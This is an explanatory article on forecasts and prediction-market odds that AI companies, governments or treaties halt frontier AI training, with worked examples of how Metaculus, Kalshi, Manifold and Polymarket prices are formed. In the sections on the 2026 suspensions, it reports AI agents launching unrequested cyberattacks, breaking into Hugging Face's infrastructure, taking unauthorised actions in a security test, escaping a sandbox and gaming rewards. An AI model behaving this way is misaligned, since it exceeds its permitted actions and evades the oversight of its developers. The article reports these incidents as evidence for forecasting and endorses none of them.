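# Forecasts and prediction-market odds of a halt on frontier AI training

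## What is being forecast, and who produces the numbers

Forecasts of a halt on frontier AI training estimate the probability that companies, a government or a group of states will stop the training of the most capable AI systems by a given date. They come from prediction markets (exchanges where a contract pays a fixed sum if an event occurs), the forecasting website Metaculus, and panels assembled by a sponsor. Public interest in the question dates largely from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. By September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for slower progress, but the two who explained what they meant, at Anthropic and OpenAI, said they did not mean a stop.

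A 10% forecast means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to. One question about an "AI pause" may concern a single company's announcement, and another a treaty among great powers. Each question therefore has resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding whether it ends as Yes or No) and a resolver (the person, company or procedure that applies them).

### Frontier training runs

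A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the parameters. A program feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. This long first stage is called pretraining. In later stages, developers use human feedback and practice problems to turn the result into a usable product. A frontier training run is the computation that produces a model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The frontier moves as models improve. The run that produced GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was at the frontier then but would be far from it now.

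A model's capability is hard to measure before the model exists, so rule-writers usually set thresholds on the computing power used to train it. Engineers count this in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A standard approximation is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per word fragment of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion fragments of text would thus need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or about 9 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a threshold of 10^25, and California's SB 53 of 2025 set one of 10^26. Both thresholds determine which developers owe extra safety duties, and neither is intended to stop developers from training models.

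The compute threshold for a ban matters a great deal because each step in the exponent multiplies the work by ten. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of peak, would pass 10^26 operations in about 29 days and 10^28 in about eight years. A ban on runs above 10^26 operations would therefore apply to a single month's run on that cluster, while one set at 10^28 would not affect its owner.

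The Future of Life Institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers regarded the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for the power of the resulting model, so a pause could apply to runs above a computation threshold. The proxy has weakened since then because better methods get more capability out of the same amount of computation. A fixed threshold may catch routine work a few years later, or miss a dangerous model trained with less computation. Leicht (2026) adds in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on computation are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that developers could probably game them fairly easily.

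### Halts and lesser measures

A halt is a stop to frontier training runs by company decision, law or agreement. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier development short of a halt. Its advocates in 2026 also call it "pacing". According to Leicht, a pause stops progress and later resumes it, whereas pacing means choosing a speed and changing it as security and institutions catch up.

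A clear case of a slowdown came in November 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and to improve alignment, the fit between what a model does and what its developers intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also less than a quarter of the six months that the 2023 letter asked for. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had said in August that it would slow work on its model Astra over cybersecurity concerns.

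Two other measures are often called a halt in headlines. In a delayed release, a company trains a model but withholds it from customers for a time. Its researchers may still use the model, including to build the next one. A restriction on use forbids particular applications, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon, without limiting training or release. The categories can overlap. Lotz also reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on its successors. This restricts the company's own use of a finished model in order to slow development of the next one.

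Leicht suggests that politicians acting in a hurry might shut down a laboratory or two, ban the deployment of new models, or assign all computing power to serving customers. Shutting a laboratory would halt frontier training only there. A ban on deployment would not halt training, since companies could keep training models they were not allowed to sell. Assigning all computing power to serving customers would halt frontier training completely, even if the order did not call it a halt.

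His three more careful designs are harder to classify as slowdowns or halts. Input limits reduce the resources that go into development, speed limits cap the progress allowed in a given period, and safety gates require a developer to meet a standard before going further. All three are nominally slowdowns, but a safety gate halts development for as long as no developer can pass it, and an input limit set low enough has the same effect. A resolver who has only the text of a law may not be able to tell whether it will slow development or halt it.

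### The three public calls

Forecasters have had three prominent appeals to react to, and the three asked for quite different things.

The earliest of these appeals is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), which drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter gives someone drafting a forecasting question more detail than most political appeals do, because it specifies who should pause, who should act if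 they don't, how long the pause should last at minimum and which systems it covers.

The letter's threshold was unclear because OpenAI had not published the amount of computing behind GPT-4 (outside estimates put it near 2 × 10^25 operations) and "more powerful" has no agreed unit. In its FAQs nine days later, the institute referred instead to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test, since a smaller model can be more capable. The institute also narrowed the scope, explaining that the pause would affect a very small pool of developers and would not ban AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market. Under the definitions given above, the letter asked for a temporary halt.

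The second call, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, came on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement is one sentence long and has collected more than 70,000 signatures. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably and strong public buy-in. They do not address it to anyone in particular, and they specify no computing threshold or end date.

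The prohibition's scope depends on how "superintelligence" is defined. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, defines it as AI capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. The preamble to the statement sets a higher bar of "essentially all" such tasks. Under either definition, a company could keep training frontier models as long as it was not developing superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, told the institute that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. A government could therefore adopt the statement verbatim without halting any training run then under way. But if companies openly train their next models as steps towards superintelligence, the same wording could stop nearly all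 frontier training. Forecasters asked about "a superintelligence ban" have to guess which reading will be used by whoever resolves the question.

The third call came from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make deliberate pacing possible, but it did not ask anyone to slow down. Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting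 model training or technical progress".

His plan has three steps, each with a different addressee.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access of the kind an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of such coordination are legally difficult, he noted, and need government support.
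3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as those can be verified.

The Associated Press article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) lists the possible agreements he described for the third step, none of which is a halt. The most feasible is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses. Joint testing of models before release is harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, is harder still.

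The endorsements arrived within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised outside evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. Only Altman made a specific commitment, and none of the three specified a pace. Berkowitz wrote that it remained to be seen whether the four men agreed on what "slow" means. Three days later, Altman wrote that pacing is not stopping and that OpenAI would not wait for Congress before slowing down, according to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026).

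At the end of November, Amodei sharpened the distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but added in a parenthesis that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, while calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A forecaster can take all this as evidence in either direction. Four rivals publicly agreed that the pace is dangerous, which makes joint action easier to imagine than it was in 2023, but two of them also said explicitly that they do not intend the kind of halt that forecasting questions describe.

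### How opinions become a number

The two best-known real-money exchanges are Kalshi, which operates under US federal regulation of derivatives, and Polymarket, where traders have mostly paid in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Suppose one of them lists a contract that pays $1 if a certain company halts its frontier training by the end of next year, and Yes costs 10 cents. A No buyer puts in the other 90 cents, and the exchange holds the full dollar until the question resolves. If the company halts by the deadline, the Yes buyer collects the dollar and gains 90 cents. Otherwise, the No buyer collects it and gains 10 cents. In either case, the other buyer loses what they put in.

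Let *p* be the true probability of the halt. The Yes buyer's average gain, in dollars, is 0.90 × *p* − 0.10 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.10, and the No buyer's is 0.10 − *p*. Both are zero when *p* is exactly 10%, and at any other value one side gains on average. A trader who believes the chance is 20% expects to make 10 cents on every Yes contract and will keep buying, which pushes the Yes price up. A trader who believes it is 4% expects to make 6 cents on every No contract, and buying those pushes the Yes price down. The price settles where neither group wants to stake more, which is why 10 cents can be read as a probability of roughly 10%. The match is only rough because trading fees, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, and the cost of locking up 90 cents for a year or more to earn 10 can each hold the price away from what traders believe.

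Manifold works on the same principle with play money, called mana. Any user can write a question, and the author usually resolves it, so the site has markets on events that no regulated exchange would list. Traders buy shares from an automated pool, so they don't need to find a partner. In its simplest form, the market holds a pool of Yes and No shares, keeps the product of the two quantities constant, and sets the probability equal to the No shares' portion of the pool. A pool of 900 Yes and 100 No gives 10%. If a user then spends 20 mana on Yes, they receive 170 Yes shares and the probability rises to almost 14%. In a pool ten times as large, the same bet would move it to about 10.4%. A Manifold price with only three traders can therefore reflect one person's passing opinion, so every price should be reported with its number of traders.

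Metaculus has no trading. Users enter a probability, which they can revise at any time, and the site keeps a public record of their accuracy. It combines their entries into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The site scores users on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, so they can expect the best score by entering what they believe. Someone who believes in a 10% chance and enters 10% can expect an average score of about −0.33. Entering 1% to look confident lowers that to about −0.47, because the penalty is much larger if the event happens. But users risk no money by being wrong, and nobody can profit by correcting a median they think is wrong.

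Commissioned panels are the fourth source. A sponsor picks the forecasters, often including superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their accuracy on past questions, and usually asks for reasons along with the numbers. In spring 2023, for example, Metaculus ran a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, where around 20 professional forecasters and subject experts considered policies for reducing AI risk. One scenario they considered ended in a US-led treaty banning training runs above roughly 10^28 operations. On average, only five or six people answered each question. The organisers published the median and warned that the results had "low to moderate resilience".

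The warning was fair, because one person's absence can shift a small panel's median. If five panellists answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, the median is 10%, but if the one who said 2% leaves, it becomes 15%. The advantage of a panel is that its members can discuss what a question means before they answer it and can record why they disagree. The sponsor's interests are also relevant, since the co-organiser in this case had written the pause letter, which was published only weeks before.

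## Odds that a leading AI company halts its own training

A company can stop its own training runs without a law, a treaty or anyone's permission, so this is the simplest kind of halt to forecast. The published odds still range from 0.1% to 40% across five main questions, which cover quite different events. In August 2026, two of the companies concerned began to do things that some of the questions describe.

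### A stop to all runs above some size

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (question 21270) has the most demanding rule. The question opened on 1 March 2024 with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a play-money market, copied the question and took its outcome from Metaculus. Both would resolve Yes if at least one of the three companies announced a stop of any duration to "all training runs above a certain size" and gave safety as its reason.

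That rule is lenient about time and size. A stop of one afternoon would have counted, and the company could have set the size threshold so high that only its next planned run exceeded it. The rule is strict about scope, because the stop had to cover "all" training above the threshold. A company that suspended work on one troublesome model while it trained another of the same size would not have qualified. Neither would one that stopped in secret or attributed the stop to a chip shortage.

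An undated Metaculus community prediction from 85 forecasters was 2.5%, with the middle half of forecasts between 1% and 5%. It had fallen to 0.1%, apparently with 133 forecasters, by the time it appeared in a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023).

Manifold's users gave the same event higher odds, at 12% with 57 traders. That price is probably from late 2024, since Manifold still had markets open at the time on what would happen by the end of that year. With 59 traders, the price was 4%. The wording cannot explain the gap between Manifold's 12% and the other site's 2.5%, because both sites used the same rule and the same resolver. The forecasts may come from different months, which would explain some of the gap. Some of the rest probably comes from the small reward for correcting a price on Manifold, where a bet against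 12% ties up 88 mana for a year or more to win 12.

The outcome was almost certainly No. When Anthropic disclosed around the start of September 2026 that it had suspended some training, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described it as the second leading laboratory to do so. OpenAI was the first, in August, more than seven months after the deadline. This is an inference from the news, not from a Metaculus resolution notice, but it is hard to see what else could have produced a Yes.

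### A joint commitment by three laboratories

Metaculus question 17104 was whether three or more frontier laboratories would issue a joint statement committing them to constrain their AI's capabilities. It opened on 17 May 2023, eight weeks after the pause letter, and closed on 31 December 2025. In Metaculus' later figures, 59 forecasters put the chance at 0.5%, down from 2.8% a week earlier. On a companion question, 67 forecasters expected about six frontier laboratories to exist at the end of 2025, so a Yes would have required roughly half of them to join the statement.

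Metaculus users gave a joint statement by three rival laboratories higher odds than a stop by a single company, although joint action by rivals would normally be expected to be less likely. They put the joint statement at 10% when the single company's stop was at 2.5%, and at 0.5% when the stop had dropped to 0.1%. The likely reason is that the joint-statement question, number 17104, concerns a promise. The three laboratories could have promised never to build models that copy themselves across the internet, or agreed on a ceiling far above anything they were then training, and still carried out every run they had planned. The 10% was therefore not an estimate of the odds of a halt, although the question could easily be included in a list of "AI pause" forecasts.

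This question also appears to have resolved as No. The closest thing to such a statement came in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* as companies within hours of its publication, Nolan reported. That was about seven months after the deadline, and the question required one more laboratory. The letter also did not commit any company to limiting its own models.

### Kalshi's contract on stopping any research

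Kalshi's contract covers far more than Metaculus 21270. Under the terms in *AIPAUSE*, a Yes share pays $1 if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model", or has paused "any other AI research", for safety reasons before the deadline. The terms give only one example of what would qualify, a stop to all models above some parameter count, which is close to the Metaculus event. Abandoning a single experiment for safety reasons could also qualify. The current version opened on 19 December 2024 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and trading ends early if the event occurs.

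The contract's full terms and its short summary differ on who can confirm a pause. The full terms name the four companies and The New York Times as sources. The summary that traders see on the exchange, preserved in February 2026 in *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* on the reference site Longterm Wiki, names only the newspaper. Under the full terms, a company's own announcement should be enough, but a trader who relied on the summary would also want to know whether the newspaper would cover the event and call it a pause. Longterm Wiki concluded that the contract was effectively a bet on the newspaper publishing a particular kind of article.

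One Kalshi user complained in January 2026 that the question was "so weird" because companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety concerns. If so, events that fit the literal rule had already happened several times, but Kalshi kept the contract open, so it had evidently not counted any of them as a Yes. Traders in the first half of 2026 therefore had to estimate both how large and public a stop Kalshi would require and how likely such a stop was.

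On 3 June 2026, ClearMarket, a site that tracks prediction markets, listed *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* at 10%. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet whose users can trade the contract, listed *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* at 13% but gave no date. Both prices reflected little trading. ClearMarket reported $4 in trades over the previous 24 hours and $5,019 since the contract opened.

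The second of those sums conflicts with Kalshi's own figure, which was already $27,258 in February. Both could be right if Kalshi counts each contract at its $1 face value and ClearMarket counts what buyers paid, which would imply an average price of about 18 cents. That is a guess, but the market was tiny by either figure. Kalshi lets one member hold a position of up to $25,000 before extra scrutiny begins, about five times ClearMarket's total, so the exchange's limits don't explain the absence of larger traders. Its rules do exclude the best-informed people, since they bar employees of the four companies and anyone with material nonpublic information from trading the contract.

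### The suspensions of August and September 2026

Eleven weeks after ClearMarket recorded its price, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. During an internal test, several of its models had broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), OpenAI said the stop was meant to ensure the technology's safety. Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused "frontier training efforts" and shifted resources towards safety.

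About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Nolan, both companies had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Both had traced part of the problem to that stage, where a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating or doing harm.

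In late September, OpenAI suspended training a second time after its agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed computing environment for tests (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The security improvements it had made after the Hugging Face attack had not prevented the escape.

Each of these three episodes appears to satisfy the Kalshi rule, because a company on the list stopped training at least one model and gave safety as the reason. Anyone who bought Yes at 10 cents in June should be owed a dollar. It is unclear whether Kalshi has paid out, or at what price the contract has traded since September if it is still open. The June price may still have been reasonable, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten and the break-in at Hugging Face became public only in July.

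The episodes also show that a Yes on this contract would be weak evidence of a halt. Two companies interrupted one stage of training for a matter of weeks and then resumed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit organisation for AI standards, told Nolan that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad-hoc decisions. The suspensions fell short even of the slowdown he wants.

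Future stops may be even smaller. Nolan reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and trigger an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. If such a pause interrupts a training run, it meets the literal wording of Kalshi's rule, even if the run resumes the same day.

### Manifold's market on large technology companies

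Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* covers an even broader event. Any company with a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion qualifies, including chipmakers, retailers and telephone companies if they are regarded as technology companies. By 1 January 2027, the company must announce a pause or a "meaningful limitation" on AI development, cite safety as the primary reason, and take some concrete action. Stopping the training of specific models, delaying a product or cutting the research budget would count. General statements about putting safety first do not count, and neither does compliance with a law, such as New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on the day of the deadline.

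The price was 25% in an undated reading, probably from 2026. Only three people had traded. The market's pool appears to have held about 100 mana. Under the simple formula described earlier, a single bet of 73 mana on No would move the price in a pool that size from 50% to 25%. Manifold offers newcomers 1,000 mana, so even a new user could place that bet. The 25% could be one user's opinion, so it deserves no weight as a forecast.

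Oddly, the market's size test did not clearly cover OpenAI or Anthropic in August. Neither had shares on a stock exchange, so neither had a market capitalisation in the ordinary sense, and a suspension by either would have counted only if the resolver accepted a private valuation or if the company's revenue was high enough. Anthropic went public on 19 November in an offering that raised $81 billion and put its value far above the threshold. Eleven days later it announced the delay to its next model that Lotz reported.

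Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* (2026), a digest of the news coverage, reports that pretraining had been due to start in November and would now start in January at the earliest. Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Under the rule, this looks like a concrete action by a qualifying company for safety reasons, announced a month before the deadline. The announcement is also another candidate event for Kalshi's resolver to consider, although delaying a run that has not begun less clearly counts as having "paused" it. It is unclear whether Manifold's market has resolved.

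### Polymarket's price for October 2026

The highest figure, which is also the least documented, comes from Polymarket. On 10 October 2026, it posted on X that there was a "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month", and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) repeated the figure for investors. Neither the post nor the article gave the contract's rules, the amount traded or the number of traders. It is also unclear how the contract resolved.

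Nothing published with the price gives a reason for it. OpenAI had suspended training for the second time about two weeks before, and Anthropic had disclosed its own suspension less than six weeks before. Traders may have expected Anthropic to follow OpenAI again, as it had in the summer. The 24/7 Wall St. article called the scenario one "considered fringe just months ago" and warned that a pause of any duration would hit suppliers of chips and power. It did not mention that Anthropic had just been through a pause lasting several weeks.

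Without the contract's rules, the 40% supports no conclusion about the chance of a halt. The contract may have required only a suspension of reinforcement learning on one unreleased model, which Anthropic had done two months earlier, or a stop to all training, which no leading laboratory is known to have done. The rules would also determine whether a stop that began before the contract opened could count, and whether Anthropic had to announce the stop by the deadline or only make it by then. The delay of 30 November does not show how the contract resolved, because Anthropic announced it a month after the deadline and it affected a run that was not due to start until November.

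### Why the odds differ

| Question | Companies | Event | Deadline | Odds | Participation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus 21270 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic | Announced stop to all runs above some size | 1 January 2026 | 2.5%, later 0.1% (both undated) | 85, later about 133 forecasters | Almost certainly No |
| Metaculus 17104 | Any three frontier laboratories | Joint commitment to constrain capabilities | 31 December 2025 | 10%, later 0.5% (both undated) | 59 forecasters at the later figure | Apparently No |
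| Kalshi | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind | Stop to any training, development or research | 1 January 2027 | 10% (3 June 2026), 13% (undated) | $5,019 or $27,258 traded | Rule apparently met in August 2026, settlement unclear |
| Manifold | Any very large technology company | Announced stop or limitation, including delayed products | 1 January 2027 | 25% (undated) | 3 traders | Rule apparently met in November 2026, resolution unclear |
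| Polymarket, via 24/7 Wall St. | Anthropic | "Pauses AI training", rules unknown | 31 October 2026 | 40% (10 October 2026) | Unknown | Unknown |

The odds are 2.5% on Metaculus 21270 and 10% on Kalshi. The extra company on Kalshi's list, xAI, can explain only a small part of this gap. If each laboratory had the same chance of stopping and decided independently, a 2.5% chance that at least one of three will stop would imply about 0.84% for each, and adding a fourth would raise the total only to 3.3%. Laboratories influence one another, as Anthropic's suspension soon after OpenAI's suggests, so a fourth company adds even less.

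Adjusting for the questions' different deadlines probably widens the gap between Kalshi and Metaculus. If the risk is spread evenly over time, a probability *p* with *t* years remaining is equivalent to an annual chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*t*). Kalshi's 10% with 212 days left is about 17% a year. Metaculus's 2.5% is undated, but it would mean about 1.4% a year if it came from the question's first day and 2.5% if a year remained. The adjustment would narrow the gap only if the Metaculus figure dates from the last seven months of 2025.

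Deadlines greatly affect the odds on otherwise similar questions. Manifold had a copy of Metaculus 21270 and a market on whether OpenAI would voluntarily pause capabilities research and development before 2027. The copy dropped from 12% to 4%, while the OpenAI market was at 16% at both points. That is roughly what one would expect if traders had not changed their minds about the companies and the copy's earlier deadline was running out, although the number of traders in the OpenAI market is unknown.

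That leaves the breadth of the event as the best explanation for Kalshi's higher price. Stopping some research somewhere is far easier than stopping every large run. Metaculus forecasters rated a promise four or five times as likely as a stop, so forecasters on a single site do respond to this kind of difference. But this evidence is not conclusive, because Manifold and Metaculus users differed by a similar factor over an identical rule, so a gap this large can arise even when the event is the same. Kalshi's June price also came about two years after the Metaculus question opened, and opinion about the companies may have changed in between.

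The suspensions of 2026 have since widened the gap between the broad and the strict questions. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed three of them in less than six weeks. A new one-year contract with Kalshi's wording would mostly be a bet on whether companies will suspend training again, and a price of 10% would be much too low. A new version of Metaculus 21270 would be harder to price because it would depend on whether a company had stopped all of its largest runs or only some of them. Even the descriptions of OpenAI's August stop by Heath and ABC News leave that unclear.

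## Odds that a government or an international agreement halts training

A company that halts its own training can restart at any time, and its rivals can keep training. A law halting training would bind every developer in a country, and a treaty could bind those in several countries. Forecasters have estimated the odds of both, but nearly all of the questions would also resolve Yes on much weaker measures, such as a permit system or a rule about training data.

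### Legal limits on training in the United States

The question closest to a national halt was Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training*, which was based on the 2023 pause letter and had a deadline of 1 January 2025. It could resolve Yes only if an executive order, an Act of Congress or a binding agency rule defined "sufficiently large" training runs by a specific threshold, such as 100 billion parameters, gave a start date, and restricted runs above the threshold.

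A permit system or penalties for developers who ignored safety requirements would have counted as a restriction, even though a company that satisfied the regulator could still have trained a model of any size. The question also required only that the government commit to a restriction, whether or not it followed through.

The market resolved No in January 2025, after 80 people had traded about 22,000 mana. One trader had commented that the chance was 15–20%. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to a halt, but it only required developers whose training runs exceeded 10^26 operations to report those runs and their safety tests.

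Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?* also resolved No. In a second question conditional on that one, twelve forecasters had expected AI to be able to develop AI software in July 2028 if the United States restricted computing power and in April 2027 if it did not. The 15-month difference suggests that they were imagining a law that would slow AI development but not stop it for long. However, the sample is small, and a country that restricts computing power might also differ in other ways that affect the date.

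### A federal AI safety law

Polymarket has twice listed a contract on whether a federal "AI safety bill" will become law. The title suggests something sweeping, but the president only has to sign a bill with at least one of these provisions:

- a ban on creating or releasing specific AI systems
- limits on how AI systems can be trained, such as less access to training data or a maximum number of parameters
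- a ban on using AI systems in certain applications, such as dealing with customers or acting on the web
- a requirement for human oversight of AI systems

Only the first two provisions could halt a frontier training run, and Congress could satisfy either without restricting frontier training. A copyright law that kept some books out of training data would count as a limit on training, and a ban on one harmful app would count under the first provision. Because a statute that halted frontier training would also satisfy the rule, the contract's price is an upper bound, though probably a very loose one, on the chance of such a statute before the deadline. The price does not bound the chance of a halt by executive order, because the rule requires a bill.

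The 2025 version of Polymarket's contract on whether the U.S. would enact an AI safety bill drew 499 traders and $110,000 in trades, according to Struct, which displays Polymarket's trading records. Yes shares last traded at a tenth of a cent. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*, an archived price page, lists the contract as resolved No.

The current version, with a deadline of 31 December 2026, opened in November 2025. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* listed it at 28% in mid-May 2026, and ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* listed it at 9% on 3 June. Struct counted 597 traders in June, a large number for a question about restricting AI. Total trading rose only from $98,173 to $99,437 between those two readings, so about $1,300 of trades moved the price by 19 points, and very few of the traders can have had much to do with the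 fall. Orrery recorded a seven-point fall on about $151 of trades on one day in May.

Kalshi has a contract with a very similar rule. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* showed it at 32% in March 2026, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* showed it at 17% by 3 June, when the Polymarket contract was at 9%. Kalshi's rule covers only products that use large language models and omits human oversight, but it adds restrictions on Americans' use of foreign models and on sales of American models abroad.

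Laws that satisfy both contracts add equally to both prices, so the eight-point gap must equal the chance of a law that satisfies only Kalshi's rule minus the chance of one that satisfies only Polymarket's. A ban on Chinese models, for example, might satisfy only Kalshi's. If both prices were right, there was at least an 8% chance that a law satisfying only Kalshi's rule would pass within seven months.

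A trader who thought this too high could have bought Yes on Polymarket for 9 cents and No on Kalshi for 83. The pair cost 92 cents and would pay at least a dollar unless Congress passed a law that satisfied Kalshi's rule but not Polymarket's. But trading in the Kalshi contract totaled only $31 in the previous day and about $7,100 since it opened. Traders could make little money by correcting the gap between the two prices, so the gap may not have been meaningful.

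Metaculus users have considered a broader event over a longer period. A list beside Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) showed a 35% chance, apparently from 104 forecasters, that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. The same list showed a 5% chance, apparently from 126 forecasters, that a federal bill on AI regulation would pass before 2026. Mandatory checks could work like Leicht's safety gates, so most of the 35% probably covers laws under which training continues.

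### An enforced international moratorium

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has the strictest rule, resolving Yes only if governments meet four conditions before 1 January 2034. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people.

1. They pause or ban the training of frontier systems beyond a defined capability threshold, or set strict limits on computing power or capability that are clearly intended to prevent AGI. The restriction must be binding or enforced.
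2. The measure covers frontier systems in general, which governments may identify by computing power, by capability, or by a description such as "transformative AI" with clear benchmarks. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not count.
3. Either the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all adopt it, or a smaller coalition of major powers adopts it and commits itself to enforcing it on everyone else. The coalition must use diplomatic pressure, such as sanctions or export controls, and make credible threats to go further, possibly with cyberattacks or military force.
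4. The measure has real means of enforcement, such as chip controls, inspections, penalties or plans to shut down forbidden training runs.

The market should resolve No if it is unclear whether governments intend to enforce the measure. A treaty that adopted the 2025 superintelligence statement word for word would probably not qualify for a Yes, because the statement has no threshold or means of enforcement.

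The rule is loose in two ways. It sets no minimum duration, so a binding pause of a few months would count. It also lets governments choose the threshold, which they could set far above any training run yet attempted. The third condition matters most for the odds because its second half makes China's consent unnecessary. An American-led coalition that threatened to shut down other countries' training runs would be enough.

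The market was at 23% in March 2026, equivalent to about 3.3% a year. Its nine traders had bet only 3,300 mana in total, in a pool of about 10,000. Under the simple formula described earlier, even if all 3,300 mana had been bet on No, a pool of that size would have moved only from 50% to 36%. Unless somebody enlarged the pool later, the market must have opened well below 50%, and part of the 23% is its creator's own guess.

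### Agreements between the United States and China

Most routes to a worldwide halt require the United States and China to agree. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covered treaties that control or monitor AI development. In October 2024 the community predictions were 1% for 2025, 20% for 2030, 30% for 2035 and 37% for 2040. The number of forecasters is unknown. These figures imply a chance of about 4% a year between 2025 and 2030 and between 2% and 3% a year afterwards, so the forecasters evidently thought a treaty was most likely in the late 2020s.

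The word "monitors" makes this much easier to satisfy than a halt, because a treaty that only required each side to report its largest training runs would count.

On a related Metaculus page, *US TikTok ban or forced sale?*, 11 forecasters gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned the Chinese-owned video app or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did not. The condition resolved Yes and the treaty question resolved No. However likely these forecasters thought a ban or sale was, their overall estimate for the treaty must have been between 1% and 5%, which is consistent with the 1% that Metaculus users gave for 2025.

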